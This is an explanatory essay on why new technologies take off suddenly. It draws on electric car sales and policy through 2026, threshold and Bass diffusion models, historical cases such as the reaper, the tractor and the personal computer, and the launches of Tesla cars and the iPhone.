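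Chinese policy also affected electric car sales in other countries. By 2025 China made nearly 75% of the world's electric cars and over 80% of their battery cells, and the IEA estimates that Chinese manufacturers' production costs are about 35% below those in advanced economies. Outside China, Europe and the United States, cars imported from China made up 55% of electric car sales in 2025, up from less than 5% five years earlier. Battery costs and policy are therefore not entirely separate causes, because some of the cheap batteries available in other countries were a result of Chinese subsidies.

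The European Union has relied heavily on carbon dioxide limits. The average emissions of each carmaker's new cars must stay under a set level, and regulators count a battery car as zero. If a company's petrol cars emit 120 grams per kilometre and its limit is 96, it can comply by making a fifth of its sales electric. It then has little reason to push electric sales further until the limit drops again.

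European electric car sales have followed these steps. When a tighter limit arrived in 2020, the electric share rose from about 3% to 10% within a year. Electric sales were fairly flat before the next cut in 2025, then jumped by more than 30%. In Germany, they rose by 50% that year even though the country had ended its purchase subsidies in 2023. Tax breaks for company cars and some cheaper models also helped.

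### What happens when subsidies end?

The United States offered buyers a tax credit of up to $7,500 until the end of September 2025. In the last three months of that year, electric car sales were 45% lower than a year earlier, and their share of car sales fell to between 6% and 7%. Some of the drop occurred because buyers had rushed to beat the deadline. Sales in the first nine months had been almost 15% higher than in 2024. But sales were still weak in early 2026, so the credit had probably increased demand as well as shifting some purchases by a few months.

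Canada ended its rebate of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars at the start of 2025, and electric cars' share of car sales there fell from nearly 17% to 11%. Türkiye raised its lowest tax rate on electric cars from 10% to 25% in July 2025. Sales dipped for a few months but were back at their June level by December. Electric cars there were still taxed far less than petrol cars, and Turkish-made ones were already cheap. The effect of a subsidy cut on sales seems to depend a lot on how expensive electric cars are without the subsidy.

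The IEA estimates that government support made up over 12% of worldwide spending on electric cars in 2019 and just under 7% in 2025. The 2025 support totaled about $60 billion, or roughly $3,000 per car. Sales grew almost tenfold while the government's share of spending fell, which suggests that subsidies alone were not sustaining the market. But these figures do not include the pressure from emission limits and sales quotas, which was growing over the same years.

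### The oil shock of 2026

A war in the Middle East pushed up oil prices in 2026. By April, the yearly fuel savings from driving an electric car in the European Union were 35% higher than in 2025, according to the IEA. From March to June, electric car sales in Australia, Brazil, India, Korea and Viet Nam were roughly double those in the same months of 2025.

Not all of that was due to oil. Sales had already grown by around 65% in Korea and 75% in India during 2025, and had more than doubled in Viet Nam. The IEA's *Quarterly sales of electric cars break records in several key markets* (2026) also credits new and continued policy support in several regions. And the shock was not enough to lift sales in China, where the whole car market was shrinking. Expensive oil led to only a handful of lead-acid prototypes in the 1970s, but in 2026 drivers could respond to it by ordering one of about a thousand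 electric models. More than a million electric cars exported from China were also still unregistered.

### Chargers and cars

More public chargers make electric cars more useful, and more electric cars make chargers more profitable. The same kind of feedback helped petrol cars after 1900.

*The Market for Electric Vehicles* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2017) used data from 353 American metropolitan areas between 2011 and 2013. It estimated that a 10% increase in the number of public charging stations raised electric car sales by about 8%, and that a 10% increase in electric cars on the road raised the number of stations by about 6%.

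On these estimates, the feedback between cars and chargers roughly doubles the effect of any outside push on sales. If a subsidy permanently raises sales by 10%, there will eventually be 10% more electric cars on the road. Investors then build 6% more stations, which raises sales by another 4.8%. The next two rounds add 2.3% and 1.1%, and the total increase comes to about 19%. Each round is less than half the size of the one before, so the increases shrink toward zero. The estimates therefore imply that chargers can amplify a rapid rise in sales that has another cause, but cannot produce one by themselves.

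The same study attributes about 40% of American electric car sales in those years to the federal tax credit, and 40% of the credit's effect to the feedback. Spending the same money on charging stations would have been more than twice as effective. Springel (2021), in *Network Externality and Subsidy Structure in Two-Sided Markets*, similarly found that station subsidies in Norway between 2010 and 2015 led to more than twice as many extra electric cars per krone as purchase subsidies did. The advantage shrank and eventually reversed as spending grew, because the first few chargers in an area help drivers much more than later ones.

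Both studies cover years when chargers were scarce and most electric cars had a short range. The feedback is probably weaker now in places with plenty of chargers. The average new battery car can go almost 380 kilometres on a charge, about ten times what people drive in a day in many countries. Chargers still matter a lot to people who cannot plug in at home. The IEA lists the lack of home charging among the reasons for Japan's low electric car sales, because many Japanese live in apartments without private parking.

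### Is price parity the tipping point?

Price parity is the point at which the new product costs no more than the old one, either to buy or over its lifetime. Many people expect electric cars to take over once they reach it. The IEA's figures for 2025 allow a rough test, using the average purchase price of battery cars:

| Country | Battery cars compared with petrol and diesel cars | Electric share of new cars |
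|---|---|---|
| China | nearly 70% of those sold cost less than their equivalents | almost 55% |
| Thailand | about equal since 2024 | nearly 25% |
| Mexico | almost equal | just over 7% |
| Türkiye | about 10% dearer | over 20% |
| Brazil | just under 15% dearer | 9% |
| Germany | about 20% dearer | about 30% |
| Indonesia | about 40% dearer | 15% |
| Malaysia | about twice the price | about 7% |

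Electric cars' market share is only loosely related to their price. Mexico had almost reached price parity with conventional cars and Malaysia was far from it, yet their shares were about the same. Indonesia's share was twice Mexico's despite a 40% premium. Mexico's prices had only just come down, so buyers there may need time to respond, and sales tripled in 2025. In Germany, emission limits gave carmakers a reason to sell electric cars even at a premium.

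Average prices can also obscure cheaper models. In Malaysia, the typical electric car cost twice as much as a petrol car, but two models cost only about 10% more than comparable petrol cars. Prices also depend partly on policy. Tax breaks and duty-free imports from China helped electric cars in Thailand reach price parity with petrol cars.

Within China, where most buyers face the same taxes and can use the same chargers, price and share are much more closely related. Electric models have displaced almost all other small cars. Battery SUVs reached price parity in 2025, and the electric share of SUV sales was over 55%. Medium-sized battery cars still cost up to 15% more than petrol ones, and the electric share was lowest in that group, at just over 40%. Still, adoption seems to build before parity rather than start there, since many buyers of medium-sized cars chose electric while prices were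 still higher.

The cost of owning a car also depends on running costs and resale value. An electric car is usually cheaper to run but loses value faster. In five large European markets in 2025, used battery cars kept about 35% of their original price, compared with about 50% for used cars in general. On a €40,000 car, that is a difference of €6,000, which could cancel several years of fuel savings. Electric cars lose value faster partly because new models are improving and getting cheaper so quickly that older ones become less attractive.

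Buyers also differ in what they would pay. Someone with a garage and a long commute may gladly pay extra for an electric car, while someone who parks on the street may refuse one even at a discount. In a threshold model, each buyer adopts once the price falls below a personal cutoff, so sales depend much more on how many people's cutoffs lie near the current price than on the average cutoff. A 2025 survey of 3,000 EU citizens found that the median price respondents would pay for a battery car was around €20,000. Fewer than 10% of the battery models on sale in Europe cost less than €30,000.

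## How can steady improvement produce a sudden rise in sales?

A product that gets cheaper at a constant rate can go almost unsold for ten years and then sell rapidly, if the highest prices most buyers will pay are close together and far below the launch price.

### The threshold model

Suppose the price falls by the same percentage every year:

p(t) = p0 × e^(-gt)

Here p0 is the launch price and g is the rate of decline. Each buyer has a reservation price, the highest price at which that buyer would choose the new product over the old one. Suppose that reservation prices have a median of m and follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve. The width of that curve, σ, measures how much buyers differ. Everyone whose reservation price is above the current price is willing to buy, so

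share willing to buy = Φ((ln m − ln p(t))/σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the fraction of a bell curve that lies below a given point.

For example, suppose a product launches at $10,000 when the median buyer would pay at most $1,000. With g = 0.15, its price falls by about 14% a year. If σ is 0.3, about two thirds of buyers have reservation prices between $740 and $1,350. If σ is 1, that range widens to about $370 to $2,700.

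| Year | Price | Share willing to buy, σ = 0.3 | Share willing to buy, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | almost 0% | 1% |
| 5 | $4,720 | almost 0% | 6% |
| 10 | $2,230 | 0.4% | 21% |
| 12 | $1,650 | 5% | 31% |
| 14 | $1,220 | 25% | 42% |
| 16 | $910 | 63% | 54% |
| 18 | $670 | 91% | 65% |
| 20 | $500 | 99% | 76% |

When σ is 0.3, the share stays under 1% for about 10.7 years and then rises from 1% to 50% in about 4.7 years. Five years before it reaches 50%, it is about 0.6%. Practically nobody buys in the first ten years, even though the price drops by almost $7,800. Between years 12 and 16, the price drops by only about $750, and more than half of all buyers switch.

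When σ is 1, the halfway point still comes a little after year 15, but the rise takes the whole 15 years. A few enthusiasts would pay ten times what the median buyer would, so the product has about 1% of the market from the start.

Unlike the logistic curve, the threshold model can also produce jumps as large as those Golder and Tellis found at takeoff. With σ = 0.3, the share willing to buy rises by about 400% between years 9 and 10, even though the price falls no faster in that year than in any other.

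### What makes the rise sudden?

The time the share takes to go from 1% to 50% is 2.33 × σ/g. For any other two percentages, only the number 2.33 changes. How suddenly the share rises therefore depends on σ/g, which measures how much buyers differ compared with how fast the price falls. This ratio is 2 years in the case with similar buyers and 6.7 years in the other.

The launch price affects only how long the product goes without a market. If the product had launched at $100,000, sales would have taken off 15 years later but just as fast. In this model, a long dormancy is no evidence that the eventual rise will be slow.

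Electric cars' share of worldwide car sales rose from 0.9% in 2016 to 25% in 2025, which implies a σ/g ratio of about 5 years. In Türkiye, the share rose from just over 1% to over 20% in three years, which implies a ratio of about 2 years. Buyers in one country probably differ less than buyers across the world, who face very different taxes, incomes and fuel prices. But tax exemptions and cheap Turkish-made models may also have brought prices down unusually fast. Sales figures alone cannot separate these explanations, because halving σ speeds up the rise as much as doubling g.

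Better quality works like a lower price. If improvements raise the maximum price each person will pay by 5% a year while the actual price falls by 10% a year, the share of people who buy grows about as fast as if the price alone had fallen by 15% a year. A rise in the rival product's price has the same effect. The same arithmetic applies when users have a minimum standard of quality instead of a maximum price, such as how reliable an AI system must be before they will give it a task.

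### The mechanical reaper

One of the first uses of a threshold model in economic history was to explain why American farmers took so long to buy the reaper, a horse-drawn machine for cutting grain. Obed Hussey patented one in 1833 and Cyrus McCormick followed in 1834, but farmers did not buy reapers in large numbers until the mid-1850s, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. The traditional explanation for the rise in sales was that the Crimean War had cut off Russian grain and made wheat expensive.

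The economist Paul David proposed another explanation in 1966. A reaper cost about the same to own whether it cut ten acres a year or a hundred, but the labour it saved grew with every acre. A farm therefore needed a minimum acreage of grain for the machine to pay:

threshold acreage = yearly cost of the reaper / (days of labour saved per acre × daily wage)

As a made-up example, if a reaper costs $24 a year and saves one day of labour per acre, then at a daily wage of 60 cents it pays for itself on farms with at least 40 acres of grain. At 80 cents, 30 acres is enough.

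David argued that most farms were below the threshold before the mid-1850s. Then wages in the Midwest rose relative to the price of reapers, which lowered the threshold. Meanwhile the average farm grew because grain production was moving from the East to the flat, fertile land of the Midwest. David later added in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth* (2003) that McCormick's original design also needed a significant improvement, which McCormick patented in 1845. The war could still have played a part, since high wheat prices gave farmers a reason to plant more.

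Critics pointed out that David compared the threshold with the average farm size, but reaper sales depend on how many farms are above the threshold, which can't be determined from the average alone. The economic historian Alan Olmstead also disputed some of the figures used to calculate the threshold, although in *The Diffusion of the Reaper*, a reply to a defender of David, he calls this the least important of his three objections.

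The strongest evidence against the threshold explanation came from records of who bought the machines. Olmstead and Rhode (1995), in *Beyond the Threshold*, found a surprisingly large number of small farmers among the early buyers. Neighbours shared reapers or hired them from each other, so two 20-acre farms could together reach a 40-acre threshold. Threshing machines, which separate grain from straw, were so expensive that travelling crews took them from farm to farm.

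Farm size is therefore a poor guide to who bought a reaper first. The threshold explanation still holds in a weaker form, because neighbours who shared a reaper still needed enough acres between them to justify buying it. Sharing also depended on local arrangements that took time to develop, which could explain part of the delay.

### The tractor

The spread of tractors is harder to explain, because their price stopped falling long before most farmers bought one. Adjusted for inflation, the price of a mid-sized tractor fell sharply between 1910 and 1920, and was about the same in the 1940s and 1950s as in the 1920s. Yet adoption sped up only after 1940. Earlier researchers concluded that farmers had been too slow to buy tractors. One of them, Sally Clarke, estimated that only half the corn belt farmers who should have bought a tractor by 1929 had done so.

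Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, explain the delay without assuming that farmers were irrational, ill-informed or short of credit. They argue that earlier work overlooked two changes:

- Tractors got better. An index based on the features of nearly every model sold shows quality more than doubling between 1920 and 1955, so a farmer in the 1950s got far more tractor for roughly the same money.
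- Labour got more expensive. Real farm wages were flat until about 1930, fell by half by 1934, and then doubled between 1940 and 1950. Working with horses took a lot of labour, so higher wages made horses more expensive to use, even though the animals themselves were cheap.

Manuelli and Seshadri built a model in which farmers choose the most profitable mix of tractors, horses, workers and land each year. They fed in actual prices and wages from 1910 to 1960, and the predicted number of tractors followed the real S-curve closely. They then held one factor constant at a time. With wages held at their 1910 level, the model predicts about 30% fewer tractors than there were in the late 1950s. With tractor quality held at its 1910 level, the prediction falls far short in every decade, especially after 1940. Holding the price of horses constant makes hardly any difference.

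This model has the same basic mechanism as a threshold model, in which well-informed people switch when the costs and benefits change. It is not strictly a threshold model, because it assumes that farmers can rent any amount of tractor time, so no farm is too small to use a tractor. In the terms of the earlier example, the price p hardly moved after 1920, but higher wages and better tractors kept raising m.

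The close fit is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of the model's parameters to match the ratio of tractors to farm output in 1910 and 1960. The fit is therefore a real test only for the years in between. The model also predicts much too steep a fall in the number of horses after 1940. One likely reason is that it lets farmers adjust fully every year, while a real farmer with a healthy team of horses might keep it. Olmstead and Rhode's *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture* describes a long period in which farms used both horses and tractors, largely because early tractors could not do every job. It also reports that larger farms were more likely to adopt tractors and that tractors in turn led to larger farms.

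The study makes a good case that slow adoption can be sensible, but it does not rule out that some farmers were too cautious or could not get a loan. Both kinds of farmer may have been among those Clarke expected to own tractors but who didn't.

### Do people just copy each other?

These models don't depend on word of mouth. A rival explanation is that people adopt a technology after learning about it from earlier adopters, so it spreads like an infection. If a share F of the population has adopted and people meet at random, the number of meetings between adopters and non-adopters is proportional to F × (1 − F), which produces the logistic curve.

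The economist Edwin Mansfield used this reasoning in 1961 to study twelve industrial innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railways. *Technology diffusion* (Stokey 2021) recounts that the time until half of the large firms had adopted an innovation ranged from 0.9 to 15 years. Firms were quicker to adopt profitable innovations and slower to adopt ones that needed a large investment. This pattern fits contagion if firms act faster on news of a profitable machine, but a threshold model would also predict it.

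The best-known version in marketing is the Bass model, which Frank Bass published in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). He tested it on eleven household products and used it to forecast sales of colour televisions. Its equation is:

dF/dt = (a + bF) × (1 − F)

Each year, a fraction *a* of the people who have not yet bought the product buy it on their own initiative. A further fraction *bF* buy it because of earlier buyers, and this fraction grows as more people own the product. (Textbooks call the two parameters *p* and *q*, but *p* is already the price here.) *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of marketing research notes, gives average values of 0.0007 to 0.03 for *a* and 0.38 to 0.53 for *b*.

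With a = 0.001 and b = 0.4, a product reaches 1% of its market after 4 years and 50% after 15, even if its price and quality never change. But the rise from 1% to 50% is fairly gradual, taking 11 years.

The Bass model fits the sudden rise in the threshold example well only if b is about 1 and a is about 0.0000002, which are extreme values. An analyst who saw only the sales figures could conclude that word of mouth was extraordinarily strong, when there was none and sales rose because the price had reached most buyers' cutoffs.

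In 2009 the economist Peyton Young looked for ways to tell such explanations apart from the shape of the curve. He compared three:

- Contagion: people adopt after coming into contact with someone who already has.
- Social influence: people adopt once enough others in their group have.
- Social learning: people adopt once they have seen enough evidence from earlier adopters that the product is worth having.

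Under contagion, adoption cannot keep speeding up once half the population has adopted, because adopters increasingly meet other adopters. This remains true if some people catch on faster than others, since the quick ones adopt early and the slow ones remain. Social influence and social learning have no such limit, so if most people are waiting for a lot of evidence, adoption can grow slowly for years and then speed up at almost any level. Young applied his tests to a 1943 survey of Iowa farmers who had adopted hybrid corn, and found that early growth had accelerated too much for contagion to explain.

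Such tests can rule out contagion more easily than falling prices. A threshold model can produce almost any rising curve, including an exact logistic, depending on how quickly the price falls and where buyers' cutoffs lie. Kandler and Steele, two researchers at University College London, likewise find that the typical adoption curve is consistent with either social learning or differing thresholds, and they suggest a model that combines both.

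The explanations also lead to different policies. Advertising and demonstrations should help if ignorance is holding people back, but someone can know all about a product and still sensibly refuse it. David points out that hybrid corn needed more fertiliser, more water and better weed control, and that a farmer who had switched completely needed cash for new seed even after a bad harvest. Hearing more about the corn's high yields would have made little difference to a farmer who could not afford all that.

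Price changes are more informative than the shape of the sales curve. Electric car sales in New Zealand collapsed when the discount ended, although people knew just as much about the cars as before. Some buyers had probably bought early to get the discount, but a drop that large is hard to explain unless the price was close to the most that many people would pay. Word of mouth may still matter, for example if a ride in a neighbour's car raises the amount someone is willing to pay.

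### What the threshold model leaves out

The simple model assumes that people buy as soon as the price falls below what the product is worth to them. In practice, they may wait for a cheaper or better version. David gives a rule for a machine that never wears out and cannot be resold. Waiting a year saves the interest on the price, plus whatever the price falls by in that year. With an interest rate r, it makes sense to buy only when

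yearly benefit > (r + g) × price

Suppose a machine is worth $1,000 a year to a buyer and the interest rate is 5%. If the machine's price is stable, the buyer should pay up to $20,000. If the price is falling by 15% a year, the buyer should wait until it reaches $5,000, about nine years after it passes $20,000. The difference between these two limits is smaller for products that wear out quickly or can be resold, but rapid improvement still gives people a reason to delay. A slowdown can therefore increase sales. If the price starts falling by only 5% a year, the most the buyer should pay immediately doubles from $5,000 to $10,000.

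For durable goods such as cars, the model gives only the new product's share of sales, and its share of units in use lags behind. In the example with σ = 0.3, the new product makes up only about 5% of units in use when half of buyers choose it, assuming each unit lasts 15 years and the total number in use stays constant.

The model also leaves out Wright's law, under which sales bring the price down. At the rate estimated for lithium-ion cells, costs fall by 20% a year when cumulative production doubles annually, but by about 3% a year when it grows by 10%. For buyers with σ = 0.3, the rise from 1% to 50% would take about 3 years if costs fell by 20% a year and about 23 years if they fell by 3%.

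This feedback can lengthen the period without a market and make the takeoff steeper. While few people buy, costs barely fall, which gives others little reason to start buying. Once sales pick up, costs fall faster and bring in the next group of buyers sooner. The real effect is probably weaker than these figures suggest, because about half of cost declines seem to come with time, regardless of sales.

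## Is a takeoff set off by price, product or marketing?

In the threshold model, a steadily falling price is enough on its own to set off a takeoff. But as real products get cheaper, they usually also get better, more companies make them, and some of those companies learn how to sell them. Marketing researchers have compared the histories of dozens of products to find out which of these changes matters most.

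### The evidence for price

Most of this research uses hazard models, which estimate the chance that a product takes off in a given year if it has not done so already:

log h(t) = b0(t) + b1 × x1 + b2 × x2 + ...

Here h(t) is the yearly chance of takeoff, b0(t) is a baseline that all products share, and x1, x2 and so on are factors that might affect takeoff, such as price. If b1 is 0.7, adding 1 to x1 roughly doubles the chance of takeoff, because e^0.7 is about 2.

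*Will It Ever Fly?* applied a model of this kind to 31 household products. Price and the share of households that owned the product were both strongly correlated with takeoff. On average, the 16 products launched after the Second World War took off six years after launch, when the price had fallen to 63% of its launch level and 1.7% of households had bought one. Products launched before the war took 18 years.

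A price that drops to 63% of its starting level in six years falls about 7% a year. Lithium-ion cells got cheaper almost twice as fast, and for much longer, before electric cars took off. So the typical product in the study started much closer to a price ordinary households would pay than the electric car did.

Many of the products took off at close to $1,000, $500 or $100, unadjusted for inflation. Some marketers believe in such price points, and MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Causes Markets To Take Off?* gives the example of a supposedly magical $500 for electronics such as CD players. But American consumer prices roughly quadrupled between 1955 and 1985, so it is hard to see why the same price would work throughout that period. About 40% of products would also take off close to one of the three prices by chance, if "close" means within 25% and takeoff prices are spread evenly on a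 logarithmic scale between $50 and $2,000.

### The evidence for new competitors

Agarwal and Bayus (2002), in *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations*, studied 30 American consumer and industrial products and found instead that the entry of new firms explained the timing of takeoffs better than price or any other variable in their hazard model. They think a new product sells badly at first because its early versions are primitive. New firms then bring out better versions, and more people want one at any given price.

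Their clearest example is the jet engine, whose sales grew while its price was rising. Agarwal told MIT Sloan Management Review that price in itself was "unimportant" in causing a takeoff. In all 30 markets, the number of competing firms began to increase before sales did.

A later paper by Bayus, Kang and Agarwal, *Creating Growth in New Markets*, lists the dormant period of each product. These are some of them:

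| Product | Dormant period | Years | Most firms in that period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric blanket | 1915–1951 | 37 | 13 |
| Dishwasher | 1915–1944 | 30 | 10 |
| Vacuum cleaner | 1911–1933 | 23 | 20 |
| Heat pump | 1954–1975 | 22 | 24 |
| Car | 1890–1908 | 19 | 233 |
| Personal computer | 1974–1981 | 8 | 93 |
| Microwave oven | 1970–1975 | 6 | 12 |
| Cellular phone | 1983–1985 | 3 | 26 |
| Compact disc player | 1983–1984 | 2 | 8 |

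Across all 30 products, the dormant period averaged 14 years, with a median of 10. It averaged 19 years for products launched before 1945 and 9 years for later ones.

Dormancy may have shortened less than these figures suggest, because long dormancies are missing from the recent end of the data. A product that went on sale in 1980 and stayed dormant for 30 years would still have had very few buyers when the researchers chose their samples, so they would have left it out. Plasma screens had a dormancy of this length, with 30 years of weak sales.

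### Can price cuts delay a takeoff?

New competitors push prices down, and low prices make the market less attractive to others thinking of entering. Bayus and colleagues modelled both effects together, using the same 30 products.

They found that faster entry went with faster price falls, and that faster price falls went with slower entry. They also found that entry had a very large effect on takeoff, while the direct effect of price was too weak to distinguish from zero. For a product with average research costs, their estimates work out like this:

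- If the price falls 10 percentage points a year faster, the share of firms that are new each year drops by about 5 percentage points.
- If that share drops by 5 points, the chance of takeoff in any year falls by more than half.

They therefore warn companies against cutting prices too quickly in a new market. Golder and Tellis's work implies the opposite advice.

The warning depends on the effect of entry, which the paper's measure probably exaggerates. The paper calculates new firms as a fraction of all firms in the market each year, then averages this fraction over the dormant period. Every firm is new in the first year, so the fraction presumably starts at 1. If 10% of firms are new in every later year, the average is 0.55 for a product that takes off after two years, 0.19 after ten years and 0.13 after thirty. A short dormancy would therefore produce a high entry figure even if entry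 had no effect on sales.

The paper tries to deal with reverse causation by replacing actual entry figures with estimates based largely on patent growth. But it counts patents cumulatively from the product's launch, and a running total grows fastest in percentage terms when it is new. Patent growth measured this way is therefore also higher for products that took off quickly.

The order of events is better evidence because it does not depend on these averages. But firms might enter a market because they can see that it is about to grow, in which case the surge in competitors would be an early sign of the takeoff rather than its cause.

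Prices in these markets fell with cumulative sales, as Wright's law predicts, only after takeoff. Before then, they were unrelated to how many units firms had sold, so something other than experience must have lowered them. Bayus and colleagues think it was competition, but electric cars got cheaper largely because of batteries made for other products.

### The personal computer

The first commercial personal computers, the Mark-8 and the MCM-70, appeared in 1974, and the better-known Altair 8800 followed in 1975. Bayus and colleagues report that sales grew by 291% in 1982, to over 3 million, which implies sales of about 770,000 in 1981. They also say that only a few thousand sold each year until 1981, which cannot be right for the end of that period.

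Computer prices fell by an average of 20% a year between 1974 and 1982, or more than 80% in total. In the threshold model with fairly similar buyers (σ = 0.3), a 20% price cut can raise the share willing to buy from 4% to almost 16% in one year. The actual increase was about that large, so it could have occurred without anything unusual happening in 1982.

New products, advertising and low-priced machines all arrived around then. VisiCalc, the first popular spreadsheet program, had come out in 1979 and given businesses a reason to own a small computer. IBM entered the market in August 1981 with a machine that started at $1,565, and advertised it with an actor dressed as Charlie Chaplin's tramp. Commodore was selling the VIC-20 for about $300 and brought out the more powerful Commodore 64 for $595. A very basic Timex Sinclair cost $100.

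The personal computer therefore fits every theory. Prices were falling, products were improving, a complement had appeared, dozens of firms had entered, and a famous company was endorsing the idea. The theory that sales take off at a particular price fits too, but that price could be $100 or $595, depending on which computer is chosen. The case does count against the warning about price cuts, since firms kept entering the market while prices fell by a fifth each year.

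### Evidence from other countries

Comparing countries helps a little, because the same product can take off at different times in different places. *The International Takeoff of New Products* (2003), by Gerard Tellis, Stefan Stremersch and Eden Yin, covers 137 launches of ten products in 16 European countries. The average time to takeoff was again six years. Entertainment products took off about four times as fast as kitchen and laundry appliances, and products took little more than half as long to take off in Scandinavia as in Mediterranean countries. Culture explained part of the difference between countries, but economic conditions explained surprisingly little.

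The second result did not hold up in a larger sample. *Global Takeoff of New Products* (Chandrasekaran and Tellis, 2008) covered 16 products in 31 countries and found that wealth mattered as well as culture. Takeoffs came fastest in Japan and Norway. Norway also adopted electric cars early, although its tax exemptions explain that better than its culture does. Japan has been one of the slowest rich countries to adopt them, so a country's general speed is a poor guide to how quickly it will adopt any one product.

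Price also looks more important in more detailed data. Most earlier studies used annual figures, but *Pricing in the international takeoff of new products* (Chandrasekaran, Arts and colleagues, 2013) used observations taken every two months for seven electronics products in eight countries. It found that a product's relative price affected its chance of takeoff, and that the effect was stable across contexts. Agarwal and Bayus studied a wider range of products, including the jet engine, but this finding makes their strongest claim, that price is unimportant, hard to accept for consumer goods.

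### How long from invention to wide use?

In a review for the UK Energy Research Centre, *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018) timed 13 technologies from invention until the number in use reached 20% of its peak. The median was 32 years, and the times ranged from 20 years for LCD televisions to 69 for the car. Measured from the first sale, the video recorder took 8 years and the car 46.

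Much of this time was growth, not dormancy. For the car, the review counts the 46 years from the Model T in 1908 to 1954, when American households had 53 million vehicles, a fifth of the 2014 figure. The table above puts the end of the car's dormancy in 1908, so those 46 years were a period of growth. The review counts them because the number of cars kept growing for the rest of the century.

The choice of endpoint also matters for other technologies. An earlier version of the review, which Gross presented in *Innovation in energy*, covered 14 innovations and set the endpoint for power technologies at 20% of a country's electricity production. The median time was 50 years. The published version uses 20% of the technology's own peak capacity instead, and the median is 43 years.

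Products that replaced an existing one took a median of 27 years from invention, compared with 35.5 for products that created a new market. Gross and colleagues suggest that replacements spread faster when they can use existing infrastructure and institutions. The electric car is a replacement that lacked this advantage, because it could share roads with petrol cars but couldn't use their filling stations.

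Policy can also hold a technology back, so that it spreads quickly once the policy changes. European rules restricted the use of gas for power generation in the 15 years before 1990. Efficient gas-fired power stations were introduced in Britain that year and were in wide use just five years later.

### The missing failures

The American studies and the UK review include only products that eventually succeeded. This makes it hard to say what causes a takeoff, because price cuts and new competitors may have been just as common among products that failed. *Eager Sellers and Stony Buyers* (Gourville, 2006) reports that 40% to 90% of new products fail, depending on the category. Most of those are minor items such as new packaged foods, but the paper also cites a study in which 47% of the companies that pioneered a new kind of product failed.

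Bayus and colleagues respond that their sample includes products that looked like failures for a long time. The vacuum cleaner had negligible sales in the 1920s, and a researcher working in 1925 would have considered it a failure. Their statistical test for selection bias also found no problem. But the test compared successful products only with each other, so it could not show how real failures differ.

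### Tesla's expensive first car

The statistical studies describe a product by its price and perhaps its number of competitors. They provide little information about what makes a product good enough to buy, which depends on its price and on who is buying. A clothes-folding machine called Laundroid, launched in 2018, had virtually no sales, which the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Case study* attributes to its huge size and unrealistic price. A product with similar faults can still sell if a few buyers don't mind them.

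Tesla planned to do this. Elon Musk, who was then its chairman and was funding much of its work, explained in *The Secret Tesla Motors Master Plan* (2006) that the company would begin with a sports car, the Roadster, and later make affordable family cars. Each later model would be cheaper and sell in larger numbers. Musk reasoned that buyers at the top of the market "are prepared to pay a premium" (quoted in World Economic Forum, 2016).

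The cost of batteries made it sensible for Tesla to start with an expensive car. At the average battery price in 2010, the Roadster's 53-kilowatt-hour pack would have cost about half the car's price of around $100,000, but more than twice the price of an ordinary family saloon. Tesla sold about 2,500 Roadsters from 2008 to 2012. The Model S, a large saloon that cost roughly $60,000 to $100,000, followed in 2012. The Model 3 arrived in 2017 with a promised price of $35,000, although the first versions cost considerably more.

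Several things besides price set these cars apart from earlier electric cars:

- **Engineering.** The Roadster could go 244 miles on a charge, about three times as far as the lead-acid EV1 on the official test of its day.
- **Design.** Musk wanted the Roadster to beat petrol sports cars, so Tesla sold it as a fast car that happened to be electric. Electric motors are good at acceleration, which carmakers had rarely used as a selling point.
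- **Distribution.** Tesla sold cars online and through its own shops, and from 2012 it built its own network of fast chargers.
- **Advertising.** It bought practically none in these years, though it got an enormous amount of free press coverage.

When Tesla began taking $1,000 deposits for the Model 3 in 2016, thousands of people queued outside its shops, and about 325,000 people paid within a week. Hardly any of them had driven the car, which was more than a year from delivery. Tesla's earlier models had evidently convinced them that it could build a good electric car, and they were waiting for one they could afford.

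Nissan had tried the opposite approach. Its Leaf, a family hatchback with an official range of 73 miles, went on sale in late 2010 for about $33,000 before the tax credit. Nissan promoted it heavily, including with a television advertisement in which a polar bear walks from the melting Arctic to hug a Leaf owner, but advertising couldn't increase the car's range. The Leaf was the world's best-selling electric car for most of the decade, yet Nissan and its partner Renault sold fewer than a third of the 1.5 million electric cars they had aimed to sell by 2016.

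Judging by sales, Tesla played only a modest role in the takeoff of 2021. Its deliveries rose from about 500,000 in 2020 to 936,000 in 2021, and that rise made up only about an eighth of the worldwide increase in electric car sales. One of the most popular electric cars of 2021 was the Wuling Hongguang Mini EV, a tiny Chinese car with a basic range of 75 miles and a starting price of around $4,500. It sold about 400,000 that year without a luxury model having come first. Tesla probably helped its rivals by showing that people wanted electric cars, but nobody has measured how much.

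### From the Simon to the iPhone

IBM's Simon, which many people call the first smartphone, went on sale in 1994, 13 years before Apple's iPhone. It had a touch screen, email and a calendar.

| | IBM Simon (1994) | First iPhone (2007) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | about 510 grams | 135 grams |
| Talk time | about 1 hour | up to 8 hours |
| Screen | monochrome | colour, responds to several fingers at once |
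| Internet | email and fax by dial-up | full web browser, with Wi-Fi |
| Price with a phone contract | $899 | $499 or $599 |
| Sold by | BellSouth, in part of the US | AT&T and Apple, across the US |
| Early sales | about 50,000 in six months | about 1.4 million in three months |

Adjusted for inflation, the cheaper iPhone cost about 40% as much as the Simon. Most of the other differences came from engineering that neither IBM nor Apple could have done in 1994, when batteries, processors and mobile networks were much worse. The Simon weighed half a kilogram and its battery lasted an hour, so better marketing would not have made it succeed.

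Engineering alone does not explain why the iPhone did better than other phones of 2007. Several rivals could already use faster 3G networks, which it could not, and it did not run other companies' apps until 2008. Its main advantage was that it was easy to use. Apple had put mostly existing components together in a way that made the web pleasant to use on a phone. (The launch of ChatGPT, which gave the public a simple way to use a kind of model that programmers already had, is a later example of the same thing.)

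How people paid also mattered. In 2008 Apple and AT&T brought out a 3G iPhone for $199, half the price of the previous model. But AT&T raised the monthly data charge by $10, or $240 over a two-year contract, so the phone was no cheaper overall. Apple sold 6.9 million iPhones that summer, compared with 1.1 million in the same quarter of 2007. The lower upfront price must have helped, though the new phone was also faster, ran apps and was on sale in many more countries.

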